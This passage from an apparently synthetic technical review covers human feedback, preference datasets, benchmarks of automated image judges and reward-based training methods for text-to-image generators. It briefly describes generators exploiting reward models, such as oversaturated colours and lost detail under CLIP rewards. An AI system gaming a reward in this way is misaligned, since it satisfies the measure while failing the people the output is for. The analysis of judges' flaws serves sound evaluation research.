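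The team trained a model on 16,000 of the pictures to predict all these marks. One network encodes the picture as a grid of features, another encodes the words, and attention layers pass information between the two. To make an error map, the model enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and gives every point a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between this map and the raters' average map. The model also predicts the four scores from the same features, and a text decoder copies out the prompt and tags each word it predicts is misrepresented.

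The model's maps of malformed drawing were moderately good. On pictures with such faults, their correlation with the raters' maps was 0.56, compared with 0.51 for a standard image network trained on the same data. The correlation was only 0.21 for prompt errors. Liang's team suspects that the raters' marks were noisier for these errors because it is unclear where to mark an absent object. Of the words that the model tagged as misrepresented, 61% were, but it found only 34% of the misrepresented words.

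Liang's team used the predictions to repair pictures made by Muse, a Google generator that works differently from the Stable Diffusion models that made the training pictures. The program keeps the parts of the error map above a threshold, widens them slightly and has Muse redraw only those areas. It makes several versions and keeps the one with the highest predicted plausibility. The paper shows successful repairs but doesn't report how often the method works. The same model finds the faults and scores the repairs, so a fault it can't detect would go unnoticed in both steps.

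The test of selecting training data is stronger. Muse drew eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts written by a language model. The team kept the most plausible picture for each prompt if its predicted score was above 0.8, and trained Muse further on those. Six people then compared the old and new versions on 100 other prompts, without knowing which was which:

| Verdict on the retrained Muse | Share of judgements |
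|---|---|
| Significantly better | 21.5% |
| Slightly better | 30.3% |
| About the same | 31.3% |
| Slightly worse | 12.7% |
| Significantly worse | 4.2% |

People preferred the retrained version about three times as often as the original. They judged only plausibility, so the pictures may have got worse in other ways. The comparison also didn't include a version of Muse retrained on a random selection of its own pictures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the way the pictures were selected.

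Later work combines error maps with written critiques. *ImageDoctor* (2025) first locates regions that may be faulty, then reasons about them and predicts the error maps. The paper also uses the model as a reward for training a generator.

### What the judgements leave out

Asking people to choose the better picture overall is a poor way to record malformed drawing. On the pictures that Liang's team had rated, PickScore's correlation with the raters' scores was 0.35 for fit to the prompt and 0.01 for plausibility. The test is somewhat unfair, because PickScore was trained to compare pictures made for the same prompt, and the correlation covers pictures made for different prompts. Even so, a score trained on users' preferences seems to carry little information about defects such as extra fingers.

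Factual errors get even less attention. Raters could look up unfamiliar terms, but none of the instructions included checking whether a scene could be true, so the Golden Gate Bridge under heavy snow would probably pass. Some supposed facts in the instructions are customs. For example, a picture of someone eating noodles by hand has low fidelity under the ImageReward guide.

The instructions to raters barely mention social bias. ImageReward had one checkbox for pictures that defame certain groups, and raters didn't tick it for any picture. The pictures could still have been biased, because the checkbox covered only demeaning portrayals and not, for example, a tendency to show doctors as men. Raters also saw only a handful of pictures for each prompt, too few to reveal such a tendency.

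Training on human preferences may even make pictures less balanced. Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred pictures made with a classifier-free guidance setting of 9 to those made with a setting of 3, and Roos and colleagues found that stronger guidance makes pictures more stereotyped. A reward model trained on such preferences could therefore learn to favour stereotyped pictures, even if no rater chose one for that reason.

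The raters are also a narrow group. Of the 57 contractors for HPD v2, 50 were under 35. Nearly 96% of ImageReward's raters had at least a college-level education, and they worked from English prompts with machine translations into Chinese. Pick-a-Pic drew on people who follow image generation on social media, and the researchers recorded nothing about their background. Ma's team trained HPSv3 only on rated pairs whose "inter-annotator confidence level" exceeded 95%, which removes most evidence of minority preferences.

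*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic's anonymised identifiers to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 most active users, rather than averaging across them. It tests each reward on 50 other choices by the same user. This approach accounts for differences between individuals, but only for people who have already made many choices.

Pick-a-Pic also contains material unfit for training. Kirstain's team blocked a list of phrases, banned some users and filtered the data, but acknowledged that sexual content remained. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examined ten random samples of 1,000 examples with an auditing method called Concept2Concept. It reports prompts for child nudity, violence, slurs and sexually explicit material, and warns readers that its findings involve child sexual abuse material. The prompts show what some users requested, but not how many of the resulting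 images are illegal. Liang's team told its raters to flag and skip inappropriate examples, which removed about 300 of the 16,000 in its training set.

Forbidden pictures in a preference dataset can affect the reward model as well as the people who handle the data. Someone who asks for such a picture will probably choose the version that shows more of it, and Pick-a-Pic records that choice as a preference. ImageReward's raters had instructions to rank the less toxic picture first, even when it fitted the prompt less well. Two reward models trained on these datasets could therefore push a generator in opposite directions on the same prompt.

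## Tests of whether automated judges are right

A developer who trains a generator on a judge's output needs to know how often the judge is right. In the usual test, researchers give the judge a prompt and two pictures, one of which people have marked as better, and count how often the judge chooses that one. Random guessing scores 50%. The results depend heavily on how the researchers pick the pairs, what they do with ties and which picture they show first.

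### How MJ-Bench built its pairs

MJ-Bench (Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested as judges 15 vision-language models and six small scoring models, such as CLIP, PickScore and HPS-v2.1 (a version of the reward model from Wu's team). All of these judges are now old, so the results are out of date, but the benchmark shows how much the design of such a test matters.

| What the pairs test | Pairs | Better picture | Worse picture |
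|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt errors | 724 | No such error | Wrong object, attribute, action, position or count |
| Violent, shocking or disgusting content | 102 | Made from a prompt without its one or two worst words | Made from the original prompt |
| Sexual content | 472 | Edited copy with the nudity covered | Picture from the web or an existing dataset |
| Malformed drawing | 421 | Sound picture or photograph | Copy with a distorted face, limb or object |
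| Blur | 700 | Sharp picture | Blurred copy |

The pairs for prompt errors came from Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and ImageReward's dataset. A vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, selected those in which only the rejected picture contained a given error. People then checked every pair in the benchmark. This process makes the right answer clearer than in ordinary preference data, where a user may have rejected a picture for any reason. But it also favours errors that a vision-language model can detect.

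### Ties can reverse the ranking

A small scoring model gives each picture a separate score, and MJ-Bench records a choice only if the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold. Some vision-language models also score the pictures separately. Others receive both pictures, analyse them in writing, rate each one and state a preference, with "cannot decide" as an option. The benchmark reports two kinds of accuracy:

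accuracy with ties as errors = right / (right + wrong + ties)

accuracy with ties excluded = right / (right + wrong)

Dividing a judge's accuracy with ties counted as errors by its accuracy with ties excluded gives the share of pairs on which it made a choice. On safety, which combines the violent and sexual pairs, GPT-4o scored 35.3% with ties as errors and 100% with ties excluded, so it chose on about a third of the pairs and was right every time. HPS-v2.1 scored 18.8% and 41.3%, so it chose on about 46% of the pairs. It picked the safer picture in 19% of all pairs and the unsafe one in 27%.

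If a developer discarded the ties, GPT-4o's labels would all favour the safer picture, although the developer would lose two thirds of the data. Labels from HPS-v2.1 would on balance train a generator to make unsafe pictures. Counting ties as errors hides this difference, and even ranks BLIP-v2, a small model that measures how well text and picture match, above GPT-4o on safety, with a score of 44.0%.

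The table shows accuracy with ties as errors, then with ties excluded. "Quality" combines malformed drawing and blur.

| Judge | Prompt errors | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.1 / 59.5 | 12.7 / 33.3 | 34.4 / 68.4 |
| PickScore | 58.8 / 64.6 | 37.2 / 42.2 | 83.8 / 89.6 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 47.3 / 70.1 | 18.8 / 41.3 | 67.3 / 93.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 10.3 / 51.9 | 30.7 / 60.7 | 23.3 / 61.2 |
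| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 55.3 / 67.6 | 6.3 / 60.0 | 66.3 / 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | 35.3 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 98.7 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2 / 69.0 | 13.1 / 95.1 | 55.7 / 96.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 / 55.9 | 13.4 / 78.9 | 11.9 / 70.4 |

Some of these figures can't be right. Excluding ties cannot lower accuracy, yet Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on prompt errors falls from 57.1% to 55.9% when they are excluded. The paper's detailed results also list GPT-4o at 92.1% on violent, shocking and disgusting content and 54.3% on sexual content, which cannot average to 35.3%. The detailed results show the same contrast between GPT-4o and HPS-v2.1, so its direction is probably right, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

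In the detailed results, HPS-v2.1 scored 87.6% on violent, shocking and disgusting content but only 15.1% on sexual content, possibly because the safe picture in each sexual pair was an edited copy of the unsafe one. Editing can leave visible flaws, so a score trained on visual preferences may favour the original whatever it shows.

### Where small scoring models did well

With ties excluded, HPS-v2.1 was the most accurate of the 21 judges on prompt errors. PickScore and ImageReward were each right about 65% of the time, more often than ten of the 11 open vision-language models. Counting ties as errors widened their lead, probably because a vision-language model that rates pictures in whole numbers often gives both pictures in a pair the same score. LLaVA-1.5-13b chose a picture in only a fifth of the pairs, and its choices were barely better than guesses.

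The small reward models had an advantage, however. PickScore, HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward had each been trained on one of the three datasets that supplied the test pairs. Even if none of the test pairs appeared in their training data, that data included judgments from the same raters and images from the same generators.

PickScore's 89.6% on quality also seems to conflict with the ratings that Liang's team collected, which showed almost no correlation between PickScore and the plausibility of a picture. The likely explanation is that MJ-Bench's quality pairs are easier. Most of them test blur, and the rest compare a picture with a damaged copy of itself. Noticing that a picture has become blurred is a different skill from noticing a sixth finger in a sharp one. (The section on rising scores and worsening images covers a later test of artefact detection.)

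### Equal scores for every group

Chen's team tested judges for social bias with edited portraits rather than better and worse pictures, because no picture in a set of doctors is the right one. The team varied the age, race, gender, nationality and religion of the people shown, for 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. They then had each judge score how likely it was that the person had the occupation or studied the subject. They defined an unbiased judge as one that gives every version the same score.

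They measured this in three ways. Accuracy is the share of pairs of portraits whose scores differ by less than a threshold. The other two measures use the average score μ and the standard deviation σ of n scores:

equality score = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ|) / (2n²μ)

dispersion score = 1 − σ/μ

Suppose a judge gives three portraits of a nurse 8, 8 and 5 points out of 10. With a threshold of 1 point, accuracy is 33%, because only one of the three pairs is within the threshold. The equality score is still 0.90 and the dispersion score is 0.80, so these two formulas can make a clear difference in treatment look small. According to the paper, the team first rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. On that scale the average can be zero, in which case both formulas are undefined.

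GPT-4o's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 55.0% for HPS-v2.1 and 31.0% for PickScore. LLaVA-1.5-7b had the highest accuracy, 83.7%, even though it was close to guessing on prompt errors. A judge that gives every picture the same score passes this test perfectly, so the result is meaningful only for a judge that can also tell good pictures from bad ones.

The wording of the question causes another difficulty. A judge that knows most nurses are women could fail by giving an accurate estimate. Equal scores are still a reasonable aim for a training signal, although they can't correct a skew that the generator already has. (The section on social bias covers a later counterfactual audit of reward models.)

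### The order of the pictures and the rating scale

Judges that compare two pictures can favour one because of its position. Chen's team tested three open vision-language models, placing the better picture first and then second. The table gives their accuracy on prompt errors.

| Judge | Better picture first | Better picture second |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 75.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 31.1% | 73.0% |
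| Idefics2-8b | 32.6% | 32.6% |

InternVL favoured the first picture it was shown, choosing it 89% of the time when judging quality. Qwen favoured the second. Idefics2 was consistent but usually wrong or undecided. In one example, InternVL compared a sharp picture of a Russian street sign with a blurred one. It chose whichever came first and each time wrote that this picture was clearer. A plausible written critique is therefore no evidence that the judge based its choice on the pictures.

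Showing each pair in both orders reveals the problem, and averaging the results stops it from inflating the score. InternVL averages 55.3%, compared with 75.8% in the favourable order. A developer can also keep only the labels that stay the same in both orders.

The rating scale also changed the results. InternVL's accuracy on prompt errors was 27.6% on a scale from 0 to 5 and 75.8% on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, between 56.3% and 63.9% over six scales. The paper's figures give little support to its conclusion that vision-language models generally judge better in words, such as "poor" or "outstanding", than in numbers. The average over all the vision-language models was highest on the scale from 0 to 10, at 37.6%, compared with 35.6% on a scale of five words and 31.7% on a scale of ten. InternVL's 75.8% is also identical to its result when the better picture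 came first, so the comparison of scales may partly reflect the order of the pictures.

### Training a generator on each judge's feedback

A judge can do well on a fixed set of pairs and still give feedback that is poor for training a generator. Chen's team therefore fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on feedback from each of six judges, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each judge labelled 4,200 pairs for prompt errors, 1,200 for safety and 2,200 for bias. People then ranked the six trained generators' pictures from 1 (best) to 6 for 100 new prompts in each category. The table gives the average ranks.

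| Judge that supplied the feedback | Prompt errors | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

The human raters did not rank pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the experiment compares the judges with one another but can't show that any of them reduced errors. The six trained generators could all be better than the original or all be worse.

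The differences between the judges may also be small. Ranks from 1 to 6 without ties would average 3.5, but the ranks here average 2.6 for prompt errors and 2.1 for safety, so people must often have given several pictures the same high rank.

Chen's team writes that the ranking of the generators largely agrees with the judges' results in the accuracy tests. This is true for safety, where, with ties excluded, the three most accurate judges produced the three best generators and the least accurate, HPS-v2.1, produced the worst. The agreement is weak for prompt errors. With ties excluded, GPT-4o was the second-least accurate of the six judges, but its generator came second. With ties counted as errors, HPS-v2.1 was the least accurate, but its generator came first.

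The bias ranking is the hardest to interpret. People compared one picture from each generator at a time, too few to show a skew in what a generator produces. The team also changed the instructions between the accuracy test, where the judges estimated how likely a person was to have an occupation, and training, where they rated how stereotyped a picture was. HPS-v2.1 can't follow such instructions, yet the generator trained with it came second, so people may have been responding partly to the general quality of the pictures.

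In a smaller comparison, the team trained generators on feedback from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3 Opus, using both DPO and DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The generator trained on Claude's feedback had an average rank of 3.00 with DPO and 5.17 with DDPO, while the one trained on GPT-4o's feedback ranked about the same with both, at 2.20 and 2.28. The harm from a weak judge may therefore depend on the training method. This comparison had no untrained baseline either.

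Chen and colleagues published a later version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that added composition and visualisation categories. GPT-4o still had the best average, and the abstract again reports that human evaluations of fine-tuned generators support the benchmark's conclusions.

### Scores that do not reward detail

MJ-Bench mostly compares a sound picture with a faulty one. As generators improve, a judge more often has to choose between two pictures that both match the prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scores derived from CLIP and BLIP have a flaw here, because they treat a prompt and a picture as though they should contain the same information. The paper offers this approximation:

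CLIP score ≈ S / √(T · (S + E))

T is the information in the prompt, S is the part of that information the picture also contains, and E is whatever else the picture contains, such as texture and background. If a prompt has 10 units of information, a plain picture with S = 8 and E = 8 scores 8/√160, or 0.63. A richer picture with S = 9 and E = 27 scores 9/√360, or 0.47, although it covers more of the prompt.

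To test this, the team had a language model expand 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and used newer generators to make pictures from the expanded prompts. They then checked how often each score was higher for the detailed picture than for the one a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen for the original prompt.

| Score | Agrees with the user's choice | Prefers the detailed picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP (contrastive score) | 63.3% | 48.4% |
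| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |

CLIP's and BLIP's accuracy was close to chance when one picture was more detailed. This flaw is weaker than a general preference for plain pictures, which would have put their accuracy well below 50%. It is much less visible in HPSv2 and PickScore, which both started from CLIP, so their training on human choices seems to have corrected much of it.

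A more basic limitation is that the test assumes the detailed picture is better, although no people compared the two. The language model may have added objects that the user never requested, and a judge that marks the picture down for them is detecting a prompt error. The team's own scores, trained on the same kind of data, were higher for the detailed picture every time. One of them is computed from the picture without the prompt, so it may have learned to recognise the look of the newer generators.

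The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to raise its CLIP score. The model's score on an automated measure of aesthetics fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and its pictures became easier to compress, which suggests they had less detail. This supports the concern about using CLIP as a reward, but it doesn't show that training with PickScore or HPSv2 would lower image quality in the same way.

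### Harder pairs and newer judges

A more demanding test came from Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. (The first Multimodal RewardBench, by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), tested judges of vision-language models' responses, not of generated pictures.) It includes 1,000 text-to-image pairs from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The researchers selected the pairs in three steps:

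1. Nine vision-language models judged every pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts. The team dropped the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed.
2. Three professional annotators, who did not know which generator had made which picture, gave their preference on a seven-point scale.
3. The team removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly, had no clear preference or tied. About half of the pairs remained.

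Annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time on the remaining text-to-image pairs. This figure is high largely because the team had removed the contested pairs. The first step lowers the judges' scores by removing easy pairs. Before annotation, it also removes pairs where all nine models preferred one picture but people would have preferred the other, so the benchmark omits many of the errors that judges share.

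Hu's team scored every judge on each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first picture gets exactly 50%. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested newer judges, including one of their own, on the same pairs.

| Judge | Hu and colleagues | Kan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | | 72.7% |
| RubricRM (9 billion parameters) | | 72.0% |
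| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | |
| GPT-5.4 | | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.0% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | |
| HPSv3 | | 60.2% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% | |
| PickScore | | 57.6% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | |

GPT-4o, the best judge overall in MJ-Bench, is now far behind the leaders, and the reward models of 2023 are not much better than guessing. Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one judge is better than another. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about three points either way, and the two teams' figures for Qwen3-VL-235B differ by almost five points.

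RubricRM writes a list of criteria for the prompt, with weights that add up to 1, gives each picture from 0 to 4 points on every criterion, and compares the weighted totals. For "two red apples to the left of a blue cup", it might give count a weight of 0.4 and colour and position 0.3 each. A picture with 4 points for count, 2 for colour and 4 for position would total 3.4. Kan and colleagues trained it on human choices that Gemini 3.1 Pro had expanded into such criteria and scores. Gemini was given people's preferences before it produced the scores, so they are partly explanations after the fact. The researchers warn against reading them as the guaranteed cause of a decision.

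The ranking of judges also depends on the collection of pairs. On GenAI-Bench (2024), Kan's team found HPSv3 ahead of GPT-5.4, by 70.9% to 64.2%, which reverses the order above. They also found wrong labels and mismatched pictures there. When they kept only pairs on which three experts agreed with each other and with the original label, HPSv3 rose to 81.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 73.9% to 84.8%. Some of a judge's apparent mistakes therefore come from wrong labels or from pairs on which people disagree. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses such disagreement with a benchmark of preferences stated in free text, so that a judge doesn't have to assume that everyone has the same taste.

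Automated judges are still weak at assessing factual errors. The supplement to the conference version of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) breaks down the text-to-image results by the source of the prompts. Judges did worst on prompts from WISE, which test knowledge of the world, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 66%. Their feedback would be unreliable for teaching a generator facts.

Across the benchmark's tasks, judges agreed with people up to 12 percentage points less often when both pictures came from the same generator than when they came from different generators. Two pictures from one generator tend to share a style and a level of quality, so the judge has to find a smaller difference. This result is the most relevant to training because reinforcement learning normally compares several attempts by one model at the same request. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) criticises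 earlier benchmarks for image editing on these grounds. A judge's overall accuracy may therefore overstate how reliable its feedback will be in training.

Some evidence indicates that the benchmark predicts how useful a judge is in practice. When Hu and colleagues used different judges to pick the best of several outputs, the judges that scored higher on the benchmark tended to pick better ones. But neither picking among outputs nor comparing a fixed set of pairs can test what happens when a generator adapts to the judge during training.

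## Training experiments on prompt errors and malformed drawing

Feedback changes a generator only when a training method uses it to update the generator's parameters. Depending on the method, the feedback may be a score, the gradient of a score or a choice between two pictures. The methods also differ in whether the generator makes new pictures during training.

### Weighting pictures by their reward

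Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, used one of the simplest methods. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 make about 27,500 pictures from 2,700 prompts that specified a count, a colour, a background or a combination, such as "two green dogs on the table". People marked each picture as good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt. They accepted 70% of the pictures for colour prompts but only 34% of those for counts. (The team balanced the collection, so these shares are not exact error rates.)

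A small network, the reward model, then learned to predict the labels (1 for good, 0 for bad) from CLIP's encodings of the picture and the prompt. It also trained on altered prompts. Given a good picture of a red dog, it had to pick "red dog" from a list that included "blue dog" and "green dog". This improved its predictions for pictures and prompts it had not seen.

The generator's training loss has two parts:

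L = average of [−r(x,c) · log p_θ(x|c)] over generated pictures + β · average of [−log p_θ(x|c)] over original training pictures

The first part is ordinary training on the generator's own pictures, each weighted by its reward r. A picture with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with a reward of 0.1. The second part repeats some of the original training, using 625,000 web pictures with high aesthetic scores, to keep the output natural. Nobody can calculate log p exactly for a diffusion model, so the usual noise-estimation loss replaces −log p.

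A bad picture gets a weight near zero, so it has almost no effect on training and does not push the generator away from making it. The generator also draws nothing new during training, so the feedback can't cover faults that appear as the generator changes.

Lee's team compared the retrained generator with the original on 120 prompts, half of them about objects absent from the feedback data. Nine people judged each comparison, and in half of the comparisons at least seven of them thought the retrained generator matched the prompt better. The paper reports an improvement of up to 47%, with slightly worse image quality. This is good evidence that feedback can reduce prompt errors, because people did the judging and some of the objects were new. However, the prompts were very simple and the generator is now old.

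### Following the gradient of a reward

Most reward models are neural networks, so a program can calculate how each part of a picture would have to change to raise its score. ReFL, which the ImageReward team developed, and DRaFT pass this information back to the generator's parameters. Suppose the last denoising step is x_0 = x + Δt · v_θ(x, t, c). The chain rule then gives

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x_0) · Δt · (∂v_θ/∂θ)

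The first factor shows how the finished picture should change, and the last shows how the parameters affect the step that produced it. Training moves θ slightly in the resulting direction, then repeats with a new picture.

The same calculation could run back through every denoising step, but the program would have to store every step's intermediate results. ReFL avoids this by jumping from a randomly chosen late step to an estimate of the finished picture. One version of DRaFT saves memory by following the gradient through only the last few steps. The broad layout is already settled by then, so these shortcuts may be better at correcting details than at adding a missing object.

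Gradient methods learn quickly from each picture, because the gradient contains far more information than a single score. They can't use a reward that has no useful gradient, such as an object count or the number of misspelt letters. They also tend to exploit the reward model. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions oversaturated colours as a typical result.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

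DDPO and DPOK need only the score itself. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and makes the successful ones more likely. The unfinished picture is the current state, each denoising step is an action, and the system receives the reward when the picture is complete.

The average reward is the sum, over all possible sequences of steps, of each sequence's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

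∇E[r] = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

No gradient of r appears in this formula, so r can come from an object detector, a text reader or a person. A diffusion model adds fresh noise at each step, which makes the next state a random draw from a normal distribution around the network's prediction m_θ. Apart from a constant,

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − m_θ‖² / (2σ_t²)

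When a picture earns a high reward, training moves each prediction towards the state that was randomly sampled at that step. DPOK also adds a KL penalty. The main drawback of both methods is that learning is noisy, because one number serves as feedback on dozens of steps.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO applies direct preference optimisation to diffusion models. It needs neither a reward model nor new pictures. Ouyang and colleagues set out the algebra behind it, which starts from the reward-tilted distribution, the ideal result of feedback training:

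1. The ideal generator is p\*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x,c)/β) / Z(c).
2. Solving this for the reward gives r(x,c) = β · log[p\*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] + β · log Z(c).
3. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of the preferred picture x⁺ and the rejected picture x⁻. Both have the same prompt, so β · log Z(c) cancels.
4. Putting the generator in training, p_θ, in place of p\* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice gives the loss:

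L = −log S( β · log[p_θ(x⁺|c) / p_ref(x⁺|c)] − β · log[p_θ(x⁻|c) / p_ref(x⁻|c)] ), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The log-ratio between the generator and the reference model replaces the reward r, so fitting people's choices trains the generator directly.

Diffusion-DPO then replaces the unknown log-probabilities with noise-estimation errors. Let g be the amount by which training has reduced the error on a picture, compared with the reference model. The loss becomes

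L = −log S( B · (g⁺ − g⁻) )

where B is a constant that includes β. Before training, both reductions are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that B is 2,000 and that training lowers the error on the preferred picture by 0.0002 and raises it on the rejected one by 0.0001. Then B · (g⁺ − g⁻) is 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44. Raising the error on the rejected picture by 0.0003 would have the same effect without improving the preferred one at all. A falling loss is therefore no proof of better pictures.

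Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, compared several generators trained on Pick-a-Pic. The table gives their GenEval results as percentages.

| Base model | Training | Average | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 43.8 | 75.5 | 5.0 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 45.9 | 79.3 | 6.3 |
| | Preferred pictures only | 48.8 | 81.4 | 7.3 |
| | ToPO | 50.9 | 84.0 | 7.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 57.8 | 87.2 | 12.8 |
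| | Diffusion-DPO | 59.2 | 86.4 | 10.8 |
| | Preferred pictures only | 54.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 |
| | ToPO | 61.7 | 90.7 | 16.8 |

Diffusion-DPO reduced prompt errors only slightly, and on Stable Diffusion XL it made colour and position a little less accurate. This is unsurprising, because Pick-a-Pic's users chose the picture they liked better, for whatever reason. Ordinary training on the preferred pictures did better than Diffusion-DPO on the older base model and worse on the newer one. Such training probably helps only when the preferred pictures are better than those the generator already makes.

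### Aiming feedback at single words

A preference pair doesn't show where the better picture is better. For a prompt about a robot with the number 42 on its chest, one picture may win because the number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO adjusts the whole picture equally. ToPO, short for Token-Oriented Preference Optimization, tries to work out from the pair itself where the adjustment belongs:

1. A frozen copy of the generator receives both pictures with the same noise added, at four noise levels.
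2. The program compares the copy's errors on the two pictures, region by region. A large difference in a region or at a noise level gives it more weight.
3. Cross-attention maps link regions to words in the prompt. Words whose regions differ most between the pictures get higher weights.
4. The program uses the word weights to adjust the region weights. A changed background that no word describes then matters less than the number on the robot's chest.
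5. Training minimises the Diffusion-DPO loss with these weights, plus a small extra term based on a blend of the two pictures.

No person marks any words, unlike in the Rich Human Feedback dataset. The label still determines which picture to favour, and the weights determine only where and when to apply the change. In a controlled test, words for the colour, shape or texture in question received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words.

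The gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is smaller than it looks, because ToPO started from the version already trained on the preferred pictures. ToPO itself contributed only the rise from 48.8% to 50.9%. The published Diffusion-DPO version scored 45.9%. Xu's team also ran two controls. GenEval accuracy was 47.1% with equal weights everywhere and 49.3% with ToPO's weights shuffled into random places. More than half of ToPO's advantage over equal weights remained when its weights were in the wrong places, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that ToPO works by finding the right words. But each control was a single run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

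The human results are more encouraging. Sixteen people compared Stable Diffusion XL's pictures for 300 prompts without knowing which method had made them. They judged ToPO's pictures more faithful to the prompt in 67.3% of comparisons with the original generator and 65.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO.

### Adding randomness to a deterministic generator

Flow-matching generators pose a problem for reinforcement learning. Once the program has drawn the starting noise, every later step follows from it, so there are no alternative actions to try and no useful probability for each step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise during training:

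x_next = x + [v + (σ²/2t) · (x + (1 − t) · v)] · Δt + σ · √|Δt| · ε

Here σ sets the amount of randomness, ε is fresh noise, and Δt = t_next − t, which is negative because t runs from 1 to 0. Setting σ to zero gives the ordinary step.

The added term in square brackets compensates for the fresh noise. The unfinished picture x is (1 − t) parts picture and t parts noise, and v is the estimate of noise minus picture, so x + (1 − t) · v equals the estimated noise. Each step removes slightly more of this estimated noise than usual, then adds a similar amount of new noise. In theory, the range of pictures at every noise level stays the same, although individual runs now differ. Each step is again a random draw from a normal distribution, so the program can calculate its probability.

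GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a method from the training of language models. The generator draws a group of pictures for one prompt, and each picture's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For counting, the reward is 1 − |N_drawn − N_asked| / N_asked. Four pictures for the prompt "three apples" might give these results:

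| Apples drawn | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −1.51 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.276. Training makes the steps behind the first two pictures more likely and those behind the last two less likely. If the other three pictures had been correct, the one with four apples would still have had a reward of 0.67, but its advantage would have been −1.73. If all four pictures are correct or all are equally wrong, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the prompt.

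Training then maximises the average, over all pictures and steps, of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − d, 1 + d) · A ) − β · KL

where ρ is the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that drew the picture. Clipping limits ρ to a narrow range around 1. For a good picture, the objective stops growing once the step is 1 + d times as likely as before, which prevents large jumps. If the generator draws new pictures after every update, ρ is always 1 and clipping has no effect. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out, the method then reduces to the same kind of gradient as DDPO's, with a KL penalty.

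*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that every step in generating a picture receives the same advantage. If an early step put an unwanted fourth apple in the layout, the later steps that only coloured it in are penalised equally.

To save time, Liu's team used 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 in testing. They report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, and that its lettering accuracy, after separate training, rose from 59% to 92%. The lettering score is an average of partial credit. A ten-letter sign with one wrong letter scores 0.9, so 92% does not mean that 92% of the signs were correct.

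### Does 95% on GenEval mean fewer errors?

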